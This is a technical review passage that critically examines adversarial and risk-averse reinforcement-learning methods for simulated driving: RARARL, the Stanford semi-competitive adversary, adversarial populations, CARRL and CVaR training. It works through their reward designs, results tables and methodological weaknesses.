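where r₁ is the reward during the adversary's step. The protagonist therefore learns to value states from which it can survive one bad action. Driving close to the wall may be fine when nobody interferes, but its value drops if a push to the right could come next. The adversary's target spans the ten protagonist steps that follow its own, so it gets credit for a crash that happens several steps after its push.

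### Which data each head learns from

The heads' disagreement is meaningful only if they train on different data. DQN keeps the last 100,000 steps in a memory and, after every four steps, draws 32 of them at random for an update. A *mask* of random whole numbers sets how many times each head counts each step. Osband and colleagues used yes-or-no masks. Pan and colleagues draw the numbers from a Poisson distribution, so a head can count the same step more than once, as in the bootstrap, a statistical method that resamples a data set with replacement.

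The paper describes the masks in two ways, so it is hard to tell how much the heads' training data differed. In one description, each pairing of a head with a drawn step has its own number, and these numbers average 0.03. Since DQN draws each stored step about eight times before deleting it, only about two of the ten heads would then train on any given recorded crash. The paper also says that each update samples five of the heads. If those five learned from every step drawn, nearly every head would eventually train on nearly every crash, and the heads would disagree much less about the danger.

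Heads can disagree even when they all train on the same data. Osband and colleagues were surprised to find that their method still explored well in that case. The heads most likely differed because they started from different random weights. Some of the variance that RARARL counts as risk may also come from the starting weights.

Using one head per drive also weakens the penalty during training. On the most direct reading of the algorithm, the Q-value comes from the head selected for that drive, while the variance comes from all ten heads. In the example, four of the five heads value the risky move at 4. The penalty lowers this only to 2.98, well above the value of lane-keeping, so these heads would still choose the risky move. The fifth would not choose it even without the penalty. The penalty would start to change decisions only at a λ of about 0.2, twice the value that Pan and colleagues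 used.

### Nine actions and a lopsided reward

The car has nine possible actions, since it can steer left, steer right or go straight while accelerating, braking or doing neither. The paper's list has "move right and decelerate" twice and no "move left and decelerate", presumably by mistake. The simulator accepts any steering angle, so nine fixed actions give only coarse control.

The reward for each step is

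r = 0.025 · v · (cos α − |sin α| − 2p/w)

as long as the car is neither stuck nor damaged. If it is either, the reward is −2.5. Here v is the speed, α the angle between the direction of travel and the road, p the distance from the centre of the road and w the road's width. The paper doesn't give the unit of speed. In metres per second, a car that drives straight along the centre at 20 (72 kilometres per hour) earns 0.5 per step. Halfway between the centre and the edge, it earns 0.25. It earns nothing if it drives along the very edge or points 45 degrees away from the road's direction.

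The penalty for a crash therefore equals the reward for five steps of perfect driving at that speed. Pan and colleagues call the reward asymmetric because good behaviour brings a small reward and a catastrophe brings a large penalty. The asymmetry is mild compared with policy A in the opening section, where the crash penalty was a hundred times the reward for a good drive. It still matters for the risk term, because a crash has to change a head's estimate a lot to show up in the variance. At λ = 0.1, lowering an action's value by 0.5 takes a variance of 5, or a typical disagreement of about 2.2, which is close to the full penalty for a crash. Heads that disagree only about how fast the car will go add little to the risk penalty.

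### The results for six drivers

Pan and colleagues trained six versions of the driver. Two trained without disturbances, one a plain DQN with a single set of Q-values and the other an ensemble with ten heads. The other four were also ensembles. Two of them trained with random interventions and two against a learned adversary, and each pair had one version with the risk term and one without. The version with an adversary but no risk term stands in for RARL, although its adversary takes turns controlling the car, while RARL's adversary applied forces.

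They then tested every driver under three conditions: undisturbed, with one random action after every ten of the driver's own actions, and with one action by a trained adversary after every ten. The scores below are the catastrophe part of the reward per drive, so 0 would mean no catastrophes.

| Driver | Normal | Random interventions | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
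| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random interventions in training | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, random interventions and risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary in training | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary and risk term (RARARL) | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

RARARL has the best score in every column. Its lead is large against the adversary but negligible in normal driving, where three drivers score within 0.02 of each other. With a penalty of 2.5, a gap of 0.02 equals one penalised step in 125 drives.

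Dividing a score by −2.5 gives the average number of penalised steps per drive. Against the adversary, the average is 1.6 for plain DQN and 0.04 for RARARL, so RARARL had a catastrophe in at most 4% of drives. A car that is stuck but undamaged also gets the penalty, so these figures aren't crash counts. Plain DQN's average of 1.6 means some drives had more than one penalised step, possibly because a car scraping along a wall was penalised at each step.

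### What each ingredient contributed

Against the adversary, RARARL improves on plain DQN by 3.9 points. Replacing the single set of Q-values with an ensemble, with no disturbance in training and no risk term, gains 1.5 points. Adding the adversary to training gains another 1.5, and the risk term adds the remaining 0.9.

The ensemble also improves performance, although Pan and colleagues credit the adversary and the risk term. Averaging ten estimates probably cancels some of their errors, which would help in unfamiliar states, such as those that follow an intervention. But in normal driving, the ensemble scores slightly worse than plain DQN.

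The risk term's value depends heavily on what accompanies it:

| Training | Gain from the risk term, normal | Gain, random interventions | Gain, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| With random interventions | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| With an adversary | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The risk term barely helps a driver trained only with random interventions when it faces the adversary, which qualifies the paper's general claim that the term improved robustness under both kinds of disturbance. Pan and colleagues explain the larger gain by saying that the term makes the adversary explore dangerous regions while the protagonist avoids them. This is plausible, because a cautious protagonist alone would stay away from the states it knows least about and never learn to handle them, whereas an adversary that seeks out those states forces it to practise recovering.

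But the comparison can't confirm this explanation, because switching on the risk term in adversarial training changes both players. The 0.9 points might come from the protagonist's risk aversion, the adversary's risk-seeking or the combination. Training two more drivers would have separated these effects: a risk-averse protagonist against an ordinary adversary, and an ordinary protagonist against a risk-seeking one.

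Training against an adversary without the risk term also worsens normal driving. The resulting driver scores −0.30, compared with −0.10 for the driver trained with random interventions. Adding the risk term removes this gap, which may be more useful in practice than the headline result, since a real car nearly always drives without an adversary.

### Is disagreement the same as risk?

RARARL penalises epistemic uncertainty, so its penalty can fade with training while the danger remains. Suppose the risky move in the example actually returns 4 with probability 80% and −4 with probability 20%. With plenty of data, every head's estimate converges to the true average of 2.4, the penalty vanishes, and the car chooses a move that crashes 20% of the time.

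Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, proved a version of this for a related algorithm. It keeps several tables of Q-values in place of a neural network and penalises the variance between them as RARARL does. If the learner tries every action in every state often enough, all the tables converge to the same values. The disagreement then contributes nothing, but their learner stays risk-averse, because each update passes the difference between expected and actual outcome through a utility function that weighs bad surprises more heavily than good ones. The result is approximately

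average return + (β/2) × variance of the return

with a negative β. At β = −0.2, this gives the risky move 2.4 − 0.1 × 10.24 = 1.38, the same as in the table of five heads. The difference is that this variance, like CVaR, belongs to the outcomes themselves, so more data doesn't remove it.

Evidence from simulated driving points the same way. Hoel and colleagues trained ensembles to take a truck across a junction with a blocked view. The members' disagreement about the chosen actions shrank during training, yet the finished drivers still collided in 1.5 to 3% of test drives in dense traffic. These ensembles acted on their average estimate, without a penalty, so they don't test RARARL directly. They do show that disagreement can fall while crashes continue. (The collision rates are higher than normal traffic would produce, because Hoel and colleagues made the other cars ignore the truck.)

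Disagreement within the ensemble is a good sign that a situation is unfamiliar. Hoel and colleagues trained the truck with crossing cars that drove at up to 15 metres per second, then tested it with cars driving at up to 25, and collisions rose sharply. Having the truck switch to a simple stopping rule whenever the ensemble disagreed too much cut collisions almost to zero, although more drives ran out of time. The rule also prevented some collisions at the original speeds, perhaps because certain dangerous situations had been rare in training.

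The paper describes no other traffic on the Berkeley car's track, and walls don't move. Apart from the interventions, nearly all the risk therefore came from not yet knowing how the car would behave, so disagreement was a reasonable measure of it. It would be a poor measure at a blind junction, where much of the risk comes from traffic the car can't see.

It is unclear whether the risk penalty was active during the test drives. In their method description, Pan and colleagues write that the car uses the mean of the heads at test time, and they mention no penalty. In the five-head example, such a car makes the risky move. The learning targets also leave out the penalty, so the Q-values themselves are risk-neutral. Without the penalty at test time, the risk term could help only indirectly, by changing which situations the protagonist met during training. However, Pan and colleagues also write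 that the risk-averse drivers choose actions by Q-value and risk term together, which could mean that the penalty stayed on. Rerunning the tests with and without the penalty would show how much of the benefit comes from cautious choices during the drives and how much from better training experience.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Pan and colleagues label their figures the "average best" catastrophe reward per episode but don't define the term. Since they tested each driver repeatedly during training, they probably took the best results along the way. Doing so overstates every driver's performance, especially if its results are erratic. If a driver's true score stays at −1.0 and each test is off by about 0.3, the best of twenty tests will average about −0.44.

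The table has no error margins either, and the paper doesn't report how many times the researchers trained each driver from scratch. Reinforcement learning can give quite different results from one run to the next, which is why Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task and Hoel and colleagues trained five per setting. Chance could easily explain the gap between −2.1 and −2.0, though probably not the one between −4.0 and −0.1.

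The test adversary was also the same kind as in training, taking one step after every ten and using the same nine actions. Only the two drivers trained against an adversary had practised for this, so part of their advantage may be familiarity. Familiarity probably doesn't explain all of it, because RARARL scores −0.1 under random interventions, while the two drivers trained on those interventions score −1.0 and −0.4. A tougher test would freeze the trained protagonist and train a new adversary to find its remaining weaknesses.

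The experiment is also limited by its single track, since repeated laps of an oval require only a narrow range of steering. A second track, a heavier car or a slippery surface would have been easy to test. Letting an adversary tamper with the controls provides little evidence about how the driver would handle the last two. The paper opens with the example of a car suddenly hit by another vehicle, but the adversary in the experiment could only misuse the protagonist's own controls.

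An adversary supplies more crashes to learn from. But their frequency depends on how often the adversary steers towards a wall, so it can't be used to estimate how often the car would crash without the adversary. Pan and colleagues nevertheless claim that an adversary gives more accurate estimates of the probability of a catastrophe than ordinary sampling, which may never encounter one.

Pan and colleagues hope that policies trained in simulation can be transferred to household robots or self-driving cars with existing techniques, but they did not test a physical vehicle. For future work, they name other safety-critical fields, such as surgical robotics.

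### Follow-ups in trading and walking

Later researchers have borrowed from RARARL without repeating its driving experiment. Gao and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated stock market, where a learning program trades a single share against replayed historical data. They judged RARARL's experiments good but noted that the method is not guaranteed to converge. RA3-Q, their algorithm closest to RARARL, combines an adversary, several Q-tables and the utility function.

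Gao and colleagues compared RA3-Q with a version trained without an adversary, across 80 experiments. They used the Sharpe ratio, which divides average profit by its variability. With a trained adversary in the market, RA3-Q scored 0.93 and the other version 0.53. With traders who act at random, the scores were 1.07 and 0.95. As on the racetrack, adversarial training helped most against an adversary and a little against random noise. The test has the same weakness as the Berkeley one, because the adversary came from RA3-Q's own training. RA3-Q also has no convergence guarantee. Gao and colleagues proved convergence for another of their adversarial algorithms, but only if the game has an equilibrium and meets assumptions that, they admit, are easily violated in real markets.

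Unlike Pan and colleagues, who use disagreement between value estimates as a measure of risk, Wu and colleagues treat it as an error that biases learning. They found that an adversary drives their learner's two value estimates apart, so they added a penalty that pulls the estimates back together. They measure risk directly from the state of a simulated walker, for example from how far its body has dropped below a safe height, and reduce the adversary's reward when the walker is about to fall. If an adversary also drives RARARL's ten heads apart, some of the variance that the protagonist avoids comes from unstable training rather than from the danger of hitting a wall.

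One of their experiments, relevant to the idea of a risk-seeking adversary, compared an adversary that eases off when the walker is already unsteady with one that attacks harder then. Attacking harder badly destabilised training and produced a worse walker. The Berkeley adversary acted on only one step in eleven, which may have kept it from overwhelming the protagonist, but the result suggests that a crash-seeking adversary could do more harm than good if it acted more often. The comparison is inexact, because unsteadiness isn't the same as disagreement between heads.

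Wu and colleagues also ran the tougher test, training a new adversary against each frozen protagonist, with five random starts per method. Their method had the highest average on all four tasks, but results varied widely between starts. On a task where a one-legged robot has to stand up, their method averaged 190 (standard deviation 191), compared with 153 (standard deviation 112) for RARL. They did not include RARARL, so its performance against a newly trained adversary remains unmeasured.

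## The Stanford experiment: how strong the adversary should be

The Berkeley adversary took full control of the car for one step in eleven, whereas Ma and colleagues at Stanford gave their adversary a small influence over every step. On the empty three-lane road from the opening section, it adds its own acceleration and steering to the protagonist's commands. Each addition can be at most 20% of the car's maximum, or 0.6 metres per second squared of acceleration and 4 degrees of steering.

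Every drive starts in the middle lane at 10 metres per second, with a randomly chosen target lane, and lasts at most 10 seconds (200 steps). Lane position makes up most of the protagonist's reward. The car earns 3 points per step within 5 centimetres of the centre of the target lane and less than 1 point anywhere else, while speed adds at most 0.5. A car 6 centimetres off centre therefore scores about 2 points per step less than one 4 centimetres off. Ma and colleagues use this reward to measure efficiency, so their efficiency scores depend mostly on differences in position that no passenger would notice.

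### Three failures of the zero-sum game

When Ma and colleagues set this up as a zero-sum game, training went wrong in three ways. Sometimes the protagonist became so cautious that it drove badly. Sometimes it failed early in training and never recovered, like the simulated walker that its adversary kept knocking over. The adversary also became predictable. Bigger disturbances nearly always do more damage, so it settled on the maximum, and the protagonist learned to counter that one pattern but coped poorly with others.

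Lowering the limit would help an inexperienced protagonist but barely challenge an experienced one. Ma and colleagues wanted the disturbance to grow with the protagonist's skill.

### A bonus for holding back

They added a cooperative term to the adversary's reward:

adversary's reward = −(protagonist's reward) + steering bonus + acceleration bonus

Each bonus is 3 points if that disturbance stays below its limit and zero otherwise. Ma and colleagues call the result a *semi-competitive* game. While the protagonist is weak, the adversary can disrupt it with mild disturbances and keep its bonuses. Once the protagonist can handle mild disturbances, the adversary has to give up at least one bonus to do harm.

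The bonus is all or nothing, so 3.9 degrees earns as much as zero. It still discourages strong disturbances, because the adversary draws each one at random from a bell curve and controls only the curve's shape. Suppose the curve for steering has a standard deviation of 1 degree:

| Centre of the curve | Chance of staying below 4° | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | over 99.9% | 3.0 |
| 2° | 98% | 2.9 |
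| 3° | 84% | 2.5 |
| 4° | 50% | 1.5 |
| 6° | 2% | 0.1 |

The bonus works mainly against constant full-strength pushing, the cause of the third failure. It hardly distinguishes a 2-degree push from none.

It also changes how much the adversary gains from a crash. A protagonist that drives perfectly earns about 3.5 points per step. In the zero-sum game, the adversary loses those points, and a crash gives it 5 points and ends its losses. With both bonuses, an adversary that stays below its limits earns at least 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 points per step for as long as the drive lasts. A crash then earns it up to 8.5 points more than an ordinary step but ends the drive, so crashing raises its total reward only in the last few steps. Ma and colleagues wanted an adversary that causes failures with the smallest possible disturbance, but with their published numbers, it would earn more by keeping the car on the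 road and slightly off centre.

### Practising against the opponent's past

Ma and colleagues trained protagonists with two algorithms. One was robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which each player trains against the other's latest version. This training can cycle without either player improving. For example, if the adversary pushes left, the protagonist learns to lean right, and the adversary then switches to pushing right.

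The other algorithm was *neural fictitious self-play*, which Heinrich and Silver (2016) developed for poker in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*. Each player trains against the opponent's average behaviour over all of training, so a protagonist that has met both left and right pushes has to stay ready for both. Each player has two networks. The first learns the best response to the opponent's average behaviour, and the second learns to imitate the player's own past best responses, which provides the average that the opponent trains against. The second network's memory holds a random sample of everything the player has done. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent actions instead, training diverged.

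The mathematical guarantees for fictitious play cover two-player zero-sum games and a class called potential games, in which one shared function tracks what any player gains by changing strategy. With the bonus, the Stanford game is no longer zero-sum, and Ma and colleagues don't show that it is a potential game.

Averaging is also harder in a car than in poker. A poker player has about three actions, and a network can give each its own probability, but Ma and colleagues fit a single bell curve to the adversary's past steering disturbances in each situation. If the adversary spent half of training pushing 4 degrees left and the other half pushing 4 degrees right, the fitted curve centres on zero. The averaged adversary then pushes left at one step and right at the next, and the pushes mostly cancel out. The protagonist gets practice against noise, but much less against a steady push from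 one side.

### Four tests, all in simulation

Ma and colleagues compared four robust policies, one for each combination of two algorithms and two versions of the game, with a baseline trained without disturbances. They ran 500 drives per test and measured the collision rate (a collision here means leaving the road) and the average reward without the collision penalty.

| Test | Baseline | Fictitious self-play with bonus |
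|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances, increasingly close to the limit | Almost as safe, but its reward fell fastest | No collisions, and the highest reward when disturbances were strong |
| New adversary trained against the finished policy | Started well, then deteriorated rapidly | No collisions, reward about 400 |
| Limited steering change | Higher reward | Fewer collisions, slightly lower reward |
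| Altered axle distances | Higher reward | Fewer collisions, slightly lower reward |

A perfect drive would earn about 700. The Berkeley study did not include the second test, which gives the best evidence for the method because the new adversary could find weaknesses that the training adversary had missed.

Ma and colleagues describe the first test as heavy-tailed, with extreme disturbances more common than under a bell curve. They drew the disturbances from a Pareto distribution and raised its shape parameter from 1 to 10, but a higher value makes that distribution's tail lighter. They also write that higher values concentrate the disturbances at the boundary. The test therefore probably involved frequent disturbances near the 20% limit rather than rare ones far beyond it.

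The other three robust policies did badly, and across the tests most of the robust methods were worse than the baseline on both safety and reward. Ma and colleagues suspect that the adversary became too strong and training settled in a poor equilibrium. They conclude that robust training helps only when it combines fictitious self-play with the bonus.

Unequal training data may be part of the reason. The RARL protagonists started from a copy of the baseline after 5,000 updates. The baseline then made 10,000 more updates with a batch size of 4,000, while each RARL protagonist made 20,000 with a batch size of 400. Ma and colleagues matched training time rather than data, so the baseline received five times as much data in this phase. If the batch size counts simulation steps, as it usually does, each RARL update used only two full drives of data, which makes the updates very noisy. Ma and colleagues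 also seem to have trained only one network per method, so luck could account for some of the ranking.

### The steering limit

Ma and colleagues designed the third and fourth tests to show whether the policies would cope with a real vehicle. They had a test car from SAIC, a Chinese carmaker, and noticed that much of the mismatch between the car and their simulator came from the steering. In the simulator, the wheels reach the commanded angle instantly. To approximate the car, they limited the change in steering to 4.5 degrees per 0.05-second step. They tested the policies only in simulation and left driving the actual car for future work.

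Suppose the wheels are straight and the policy commands 20 degrees:

| Time since the command | Steering angle | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 4.5° | 15.5° |
| 0.10 s | 9° | 11° |
| 0.15 s | 13.5° | 6.5° |
| 0.20 s | 18° | 2° |
| 0.25 s | 20° | 0° |

During training, the adversary could alter the steering by at most 4 degrees, so for the first three steps the shortfall is larger than any the policy was trained against. The shortfall stays within the adversary's range only if the command changes by 8.5 degrees or less. Even then, the adversary would have trouble imitating it, because the shortfall depends on where the wheels currently point, and the state contains only the car's position, speed and heading.

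Training against an adversary may have made this problem worse. If a steering disturbance swings from 4 degrees left to 4 degrees right, the policy must change its command by 8 degrees to cancel it, which the limited steering can't deliver in one step. A policy that relies on such quick corrections will make them late, whereas one that steers gently never reaches the limit. This could explain why several robust policies crashed more than the baseline, although Ma and colleagues did not check how abruptly each policy steered.

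The axle test was closer to the training conditions. Ma and colleagues varied the distance from the car's centre of mass to each axle between 0.5 and 2.5 metres. They give the training value as 1.5 metres in one place and 1 metre in another. At 1.5 metres, the axles are 3 metres apart. A car with axles 1 metre apart turns about three times as sharply, so a 2-degree steering command has the effect of 6 degrees, a 4-degree difference that the adversary could just have produced. With axles 5 metres apart, the adversary could have produced the difference for commands of up to 10 degrees. Most of the robust policies still did poorly, even though much of the mismatch in gentle driving was within the adversary's range, so the limited range can't be the only reason they failed.

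### How alternating training becomes unstable

The single-variable system that Zhang and colleagues destabilised by alternating training is small enough to work through by hand. Call the deviation x. The controller responds with a force of k·x and the adversary with a force of l·x, which gives

next deviation = (2.7 − 0.45·k + 0.15·l) · x

cost of the step = (1 + k² − 2.07·l²) · x²

The controller tries to keep the total cost low, and the adversary tries to raise it. The last term subtracts a penalty for the force the adversary uses, which lowers the total cost.

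Zhang and colleagues start with k = 4.6. Without an adversary, each deviation is 0.63 times the last, so the system is stable. With an adversary at l = 2.5, the factor rises just above 1, and deviations grow forever. The penalty for each step is still positive at that point (about 9·x²), so the adversary can raise the total without limit.

At k = 6.6, the adversary would need l ≈ −4.9 to destabilise the system. The penalty for using that much force outweighs the gain, so the adversary stops at l = −2.56 and the system remains stable. Zhang and colleagues call a controller with this property *robustly stabilising*.

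Then the controller trains while the adversary stays frozen at −2.56. The cost of a step is now (1 + k² − 13.6)·x², which is negative for any k below about 3.5. At k = 2.9, deviations grow again, and the cost of each step becomes more negative as they grow. The controller can lower its cost without limit this way because the frozen adversary keeps applying force, which is subtracted from the controller's cost, whereas an adversary that was still learning would stop.

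One fix, mentioned in earlier sections, is to retrain the adversary fully after each small step by the controller. Zhang and colleagues also propose adjusting the controller before the game starts until it cannot amplify any disturbance beyond a set bound. After this adjustment, even the simplest alternation, in which the players take turns making one small step each, converged in their example.

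The RARL protagonists at Stanford started from a policy trained without disturbances, and nothing guaranteed that it could withstand a fully trained adversary. The comparison with linear systems is loose, since a car isn't one and the Stanford adversary had a hard limit on its force. Still, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* notes that for systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller.

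Researchers were still working on this in late 2025. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives both players an ensemble of value estimates to steady their learning. The Berkeley protagonist always penalizes an action when its estimates disagree, but this method explores more in response to disagreement early in training and becomes more conservative later. It beat earlier adversarial methods in simulated walking and balancing tasks, but it has no driving results.

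### Rewarding difficulty that a better driver could handle

The Stanford bonus depends on the size of the disturbance, which is a poor guide when the adversary controls another car. A small change in that car's speed can close the only gap in traffic. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, base the adversary's reward on what a better driver could achieve:

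adversary's reward = α · (−protagonist's return) + (1 − α) · best achievable return

Training a third policy in the same situation gives an estimate of the best achievable return. Suppose the adversary can create two situations. In the first, every driver scores −10. In the second, the protagonist scores −5 but a better driver could score +10. With α = 1, the game is zero-sum, and the adversary chooses the first situation because it earns 10 there and only 5 in the second. With α = 0.5, it earns 0 in the first and 7.5 in the second, so it chooses the second, which the protagonist can learn from.

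Huang and colleagues tested this on a motorway slip road, where the adversary controls how aggressively a car in the main lane accelerates. After about 20 training rounds, the zero-sum adversary had learned to block the lane, and the protagonist drove into the end of the ramp. With α = 0.5, the protagonist learned to merge and then immediately move to the far lane, and it handled other levels of aggressiveness much better. The far lane was safe partly because the other car could not change lanes.

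In a second task, landing a simulated spacecraft whose controls respond late, α values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well. At 0.6 the protagonist was already too cautious, and at 0 it wasn't robust.

### Several adversaries instead of one

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue that training against a single adversary is a problem however strong the adversary is. They imagine a robot walking east while an adversary creates wind from the north or the south. If the wind in a given spot always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there and may fall over when the wind stops. If the direction varies randomly from moment to moment, the robot learns that the wind cancels out. Neither adversary prepares it for a strong, steady wind from an unknown side. The averaged adversary in the Stanford study has a similar weakness.

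Their remedy is to train several adversaries from different random starts and pick one for each episode, so a steady north wind in one episode can be followed by a steady south wind in the next. Like the Stanford adversary, these adversaries add a limited amount to the protagonist's actions.

To test for overfitting, they swapped adversaries between training runs. Policies trained against one adversary did well against their own and very badly against those from other runs. Policies trained against three held up against all of them. Vinitsky and colleagues then changed the friction of individual body parts. These are the average returns over ten training runs, with a comparison method that randomly varies mass and friction during training:

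| Simulated body | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The gain from extra adversaries is large for Hopper, moderate for HalfCheetah and negligible for Ant. In a longer series on Hopper, performance peaked at three adversaries, perhaps because they share a fixed amount of data, so each gets less training as more are added. Random variation did best on two bodies but failed on HalfCheetah, where the policy learned to handle slippery ground at the expense of all other conditions.

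Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries that only alter actions may be unable to imitate changes in mass or friction. More adversaries would not have helped with the Stanford experiment's 4-degree steering limit either, because it would have applied to each of them.

### Attacks at critical moments

A recent method limits how often the adversary acts. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, argue that danger on the road is concentrated in a few moments, and that a policy disturbed at every step becomes needlessly cautious. Their method, CARRL, trains a driving policy in the SUMO traffic simulator to turn left across traffic without a protected signal. The policy controls only the car's acceleration. A drive lasts at most 30 steps, and the adversary may attack in no more than five of them.

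The adversary attacks the car's observations. The driving policy receives 26 numbers, which describe the car's own speed and heading and the distance, direction and motion of up to six nearby vehicles. At each step, the adversary selects whether to attack and a target acceleration for the car. If it attacks, a search procedure makes small changes to the 26 numbers to bring the policy's output as close as possible to that target. The search requires full access to the policy's network, so the attack is much more precise than the interference from dirt on a sensor.

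The adversary earns 1 point for a collision and nothing otherwise. The driving policy earns its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 for a collision. The adversary therefore gains nothing by merely slowing the car down, whereas in a zero-sum game it would. Unlike the Stanford adversary with its bonus, it is rewarded only for causing a crash.

Few steps are attacked, so Wei and colleagues store those steps in a separate memory and draw half of each training batch from it. They also require the policy to respond to the altered numbers almost as it would to the true ones.

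These are the collision rates over 500 drives per training run, as the permitted change to each number increases:

| Permitted change | Ordinary RL (PPO) | RL with a safety constraint (SAC_Lag) | Trained against constant attacks (DARRL) | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 82.2% | 31.8% | 51.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 50.5% | 57.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.07 | 90.0% | 61.3% | 65.2% | 38.7% |

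CARRL has a large lead, but its protection weakens abruptly between 0.05 and 0.07. Wei and colleagues summarise the results as a reduction in collisions of at least 22.66%. That figure is the gap in percentage points in the last row, where the relative reduction is 37%. They don't say how they scale the 26 numbers. If they divide distances by the 200-metre sensing range, a change of 0.03 misplaces a vehicle by 6 metres, and a change of 0.07 misplaces it by 14 metres.

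CARRL's robustness comes with lower speed. Without attacks, the CARRL car averages 11.0 metres per second and the PPO car 13.0, and both complete every turn. The comparison also favours CARRL because it was trained against exactly this kind of attack, and most of the other policies were not.

A fairer test removed the limit of five attacks and compared CARRL with a version trained against constant attacks. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. If these are also percentage points, the share of drives in which the car neither crashed nor completed the turn was about 33 points higher. Presumably the car was still waiting when time ran out. That is safer than a collision, but attacking only at critical moments was supposed to prevent this over-caution.

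Training a policy to respond alike to true and altered readings carries a risk. The policy can meet this requirement by recognising false readings, but also by reacting less to other vehicles in general, which would be dangerous when a reading changes because a car really has moved. CARRL's clean record without attacks is reassuring, and it also did well in lighter and denser traffic. But the other cars in these tests all followed SUMO's standard driving rules, so none of them did anything that called for a sudden reaction.

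## Training for the worst few percent of drives

The adversaries in the Berkeley and Stanford experiments create trouble that a simulator would rarely produce by itself. Training on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of drives, needs no adversary. The policy drives many times under ordinary conditions and learns from the drives that went worst. But the worst 1% of drives provide very little data.

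### Following a leader that may brake hard

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) studied this difficulty in the Driving Game, a simulation in which a car has to follow another as closely as possible for 30 seconds without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the simulation picks the leading car's next move at random, regardless of what the follower is doing. The leading car drives straight on (35%), accelerates (30%), slows down (24.8%), changes lane (10%) or brakes hard (0.2%). With 20 moves per drive, the chance of at least one hard brake is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 3.9%.

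The follower acts every half second. It can carry on, accelerate, brake, or steer left or right, and it receives the leader's relative position and speed with a delay of 0.7 seconds, which represents reaction time. Up to 1.2 seconds can therefore pass before it responds to a hard brake. If the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap has by then shrunk by 4.3 metres and the follower is 7.2 metres per second faster than the leader. To avoid a crash, the follower has to keep its distance all the time, including in the 96% of drives without a hard brake, where doing so only reduces its reward.

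### Four useful drives out of 400

The usual way to optimise CVaR is a *policy gradient*. The policy network gives each action a probability, and after every batch of drives the algorithm adjusts those probabilities. Ordinary policy gradient learns from the whole batch. The CVaR version keeps only the worst drives:

update = 1/(αN) × sum over the worst αN drives of (R − q) × Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

N is the number of drives in the batch, R is the return of a drive, and q is the best return among the worst αN drives. The last sum is the direction of parameter change that makes a drive's actions more likely. Only the worst αN drives count towards the update, and since R − q is never positive for them, the update can only make their actions less likely.

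Greenberg and colleagues used α = 1% and batches of 400, so each batch leaves only the four worst drives to learn from. Suppose their returns are −40, −22, −15 and −12. Then q is −12 and the factors (return minus q) are −28, −10, −3 and 0, so the fourth drive has no effect either. Over 500 batches, at most 2,000 of the car's 200,000 drives influence the policy. About 16 drives in a full-length batch contain a hard brake, but the method discards most of them, including any that the follower handled well.

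Discarding the good drives causes a second problem, which Greenberg and colleagues call *blindness to success*. They demonstrate it in a maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. Averaged over all episodes, the guard deducts 6.4 points, which is less than the detour loses in extra steps, so a policy that maximises the mean takes the short route. In the worst 5% of episodes, however, the guard deducts about 76 points on average, so the long route has the better CVaR.

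The standard CVaR method, GCVaR, learned to avoid the guard and then got stuck. At one stage, half of its training episodes reached the target by the long route, but none of these were among the worst 5%. In the worst episodes, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target and lost all 32 points. Because these episodes all had the same return, R − q was zero for each of them, and learning stopped.

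Larger batches don't help. Greenberg and colleagues proved that if a quarter of episodes share the lowest return and α is 5%, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million, even with 400 episodes per batch. A car learning to cross a junction could get stuck in the same way if most early drives time out with the same low score, because the few that cross safely would never be used to update the policy.

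### Harder leaders and a gradual risk level

CeSoR makes two changes. First, it tightens the risk level gradually. Training starts at α = 100%, which is ordinary policy gradient, and reaches the target level after 80% of the updates. In the Driving Game, the level is about 50% at update 200 and 1% from update 400 onwards. Good drives count early on, so the policy can learn from them before training narrows to the worst drives.

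On its own, this makes the policy less risk-averse. In the maze, the policy learned the short route while the level was high. By the time the level had fallen, the long route no longer occurred in training.

The second change makes difficult conditions more common. A sampler controls the probabilities of the leader's five moves. After each batch, it shifts them towards the moves the leader made in the lowest-scoring drives (the *cross-entropy method*). One drive in five uses the original leader, so training still covers the whole range of conditions.

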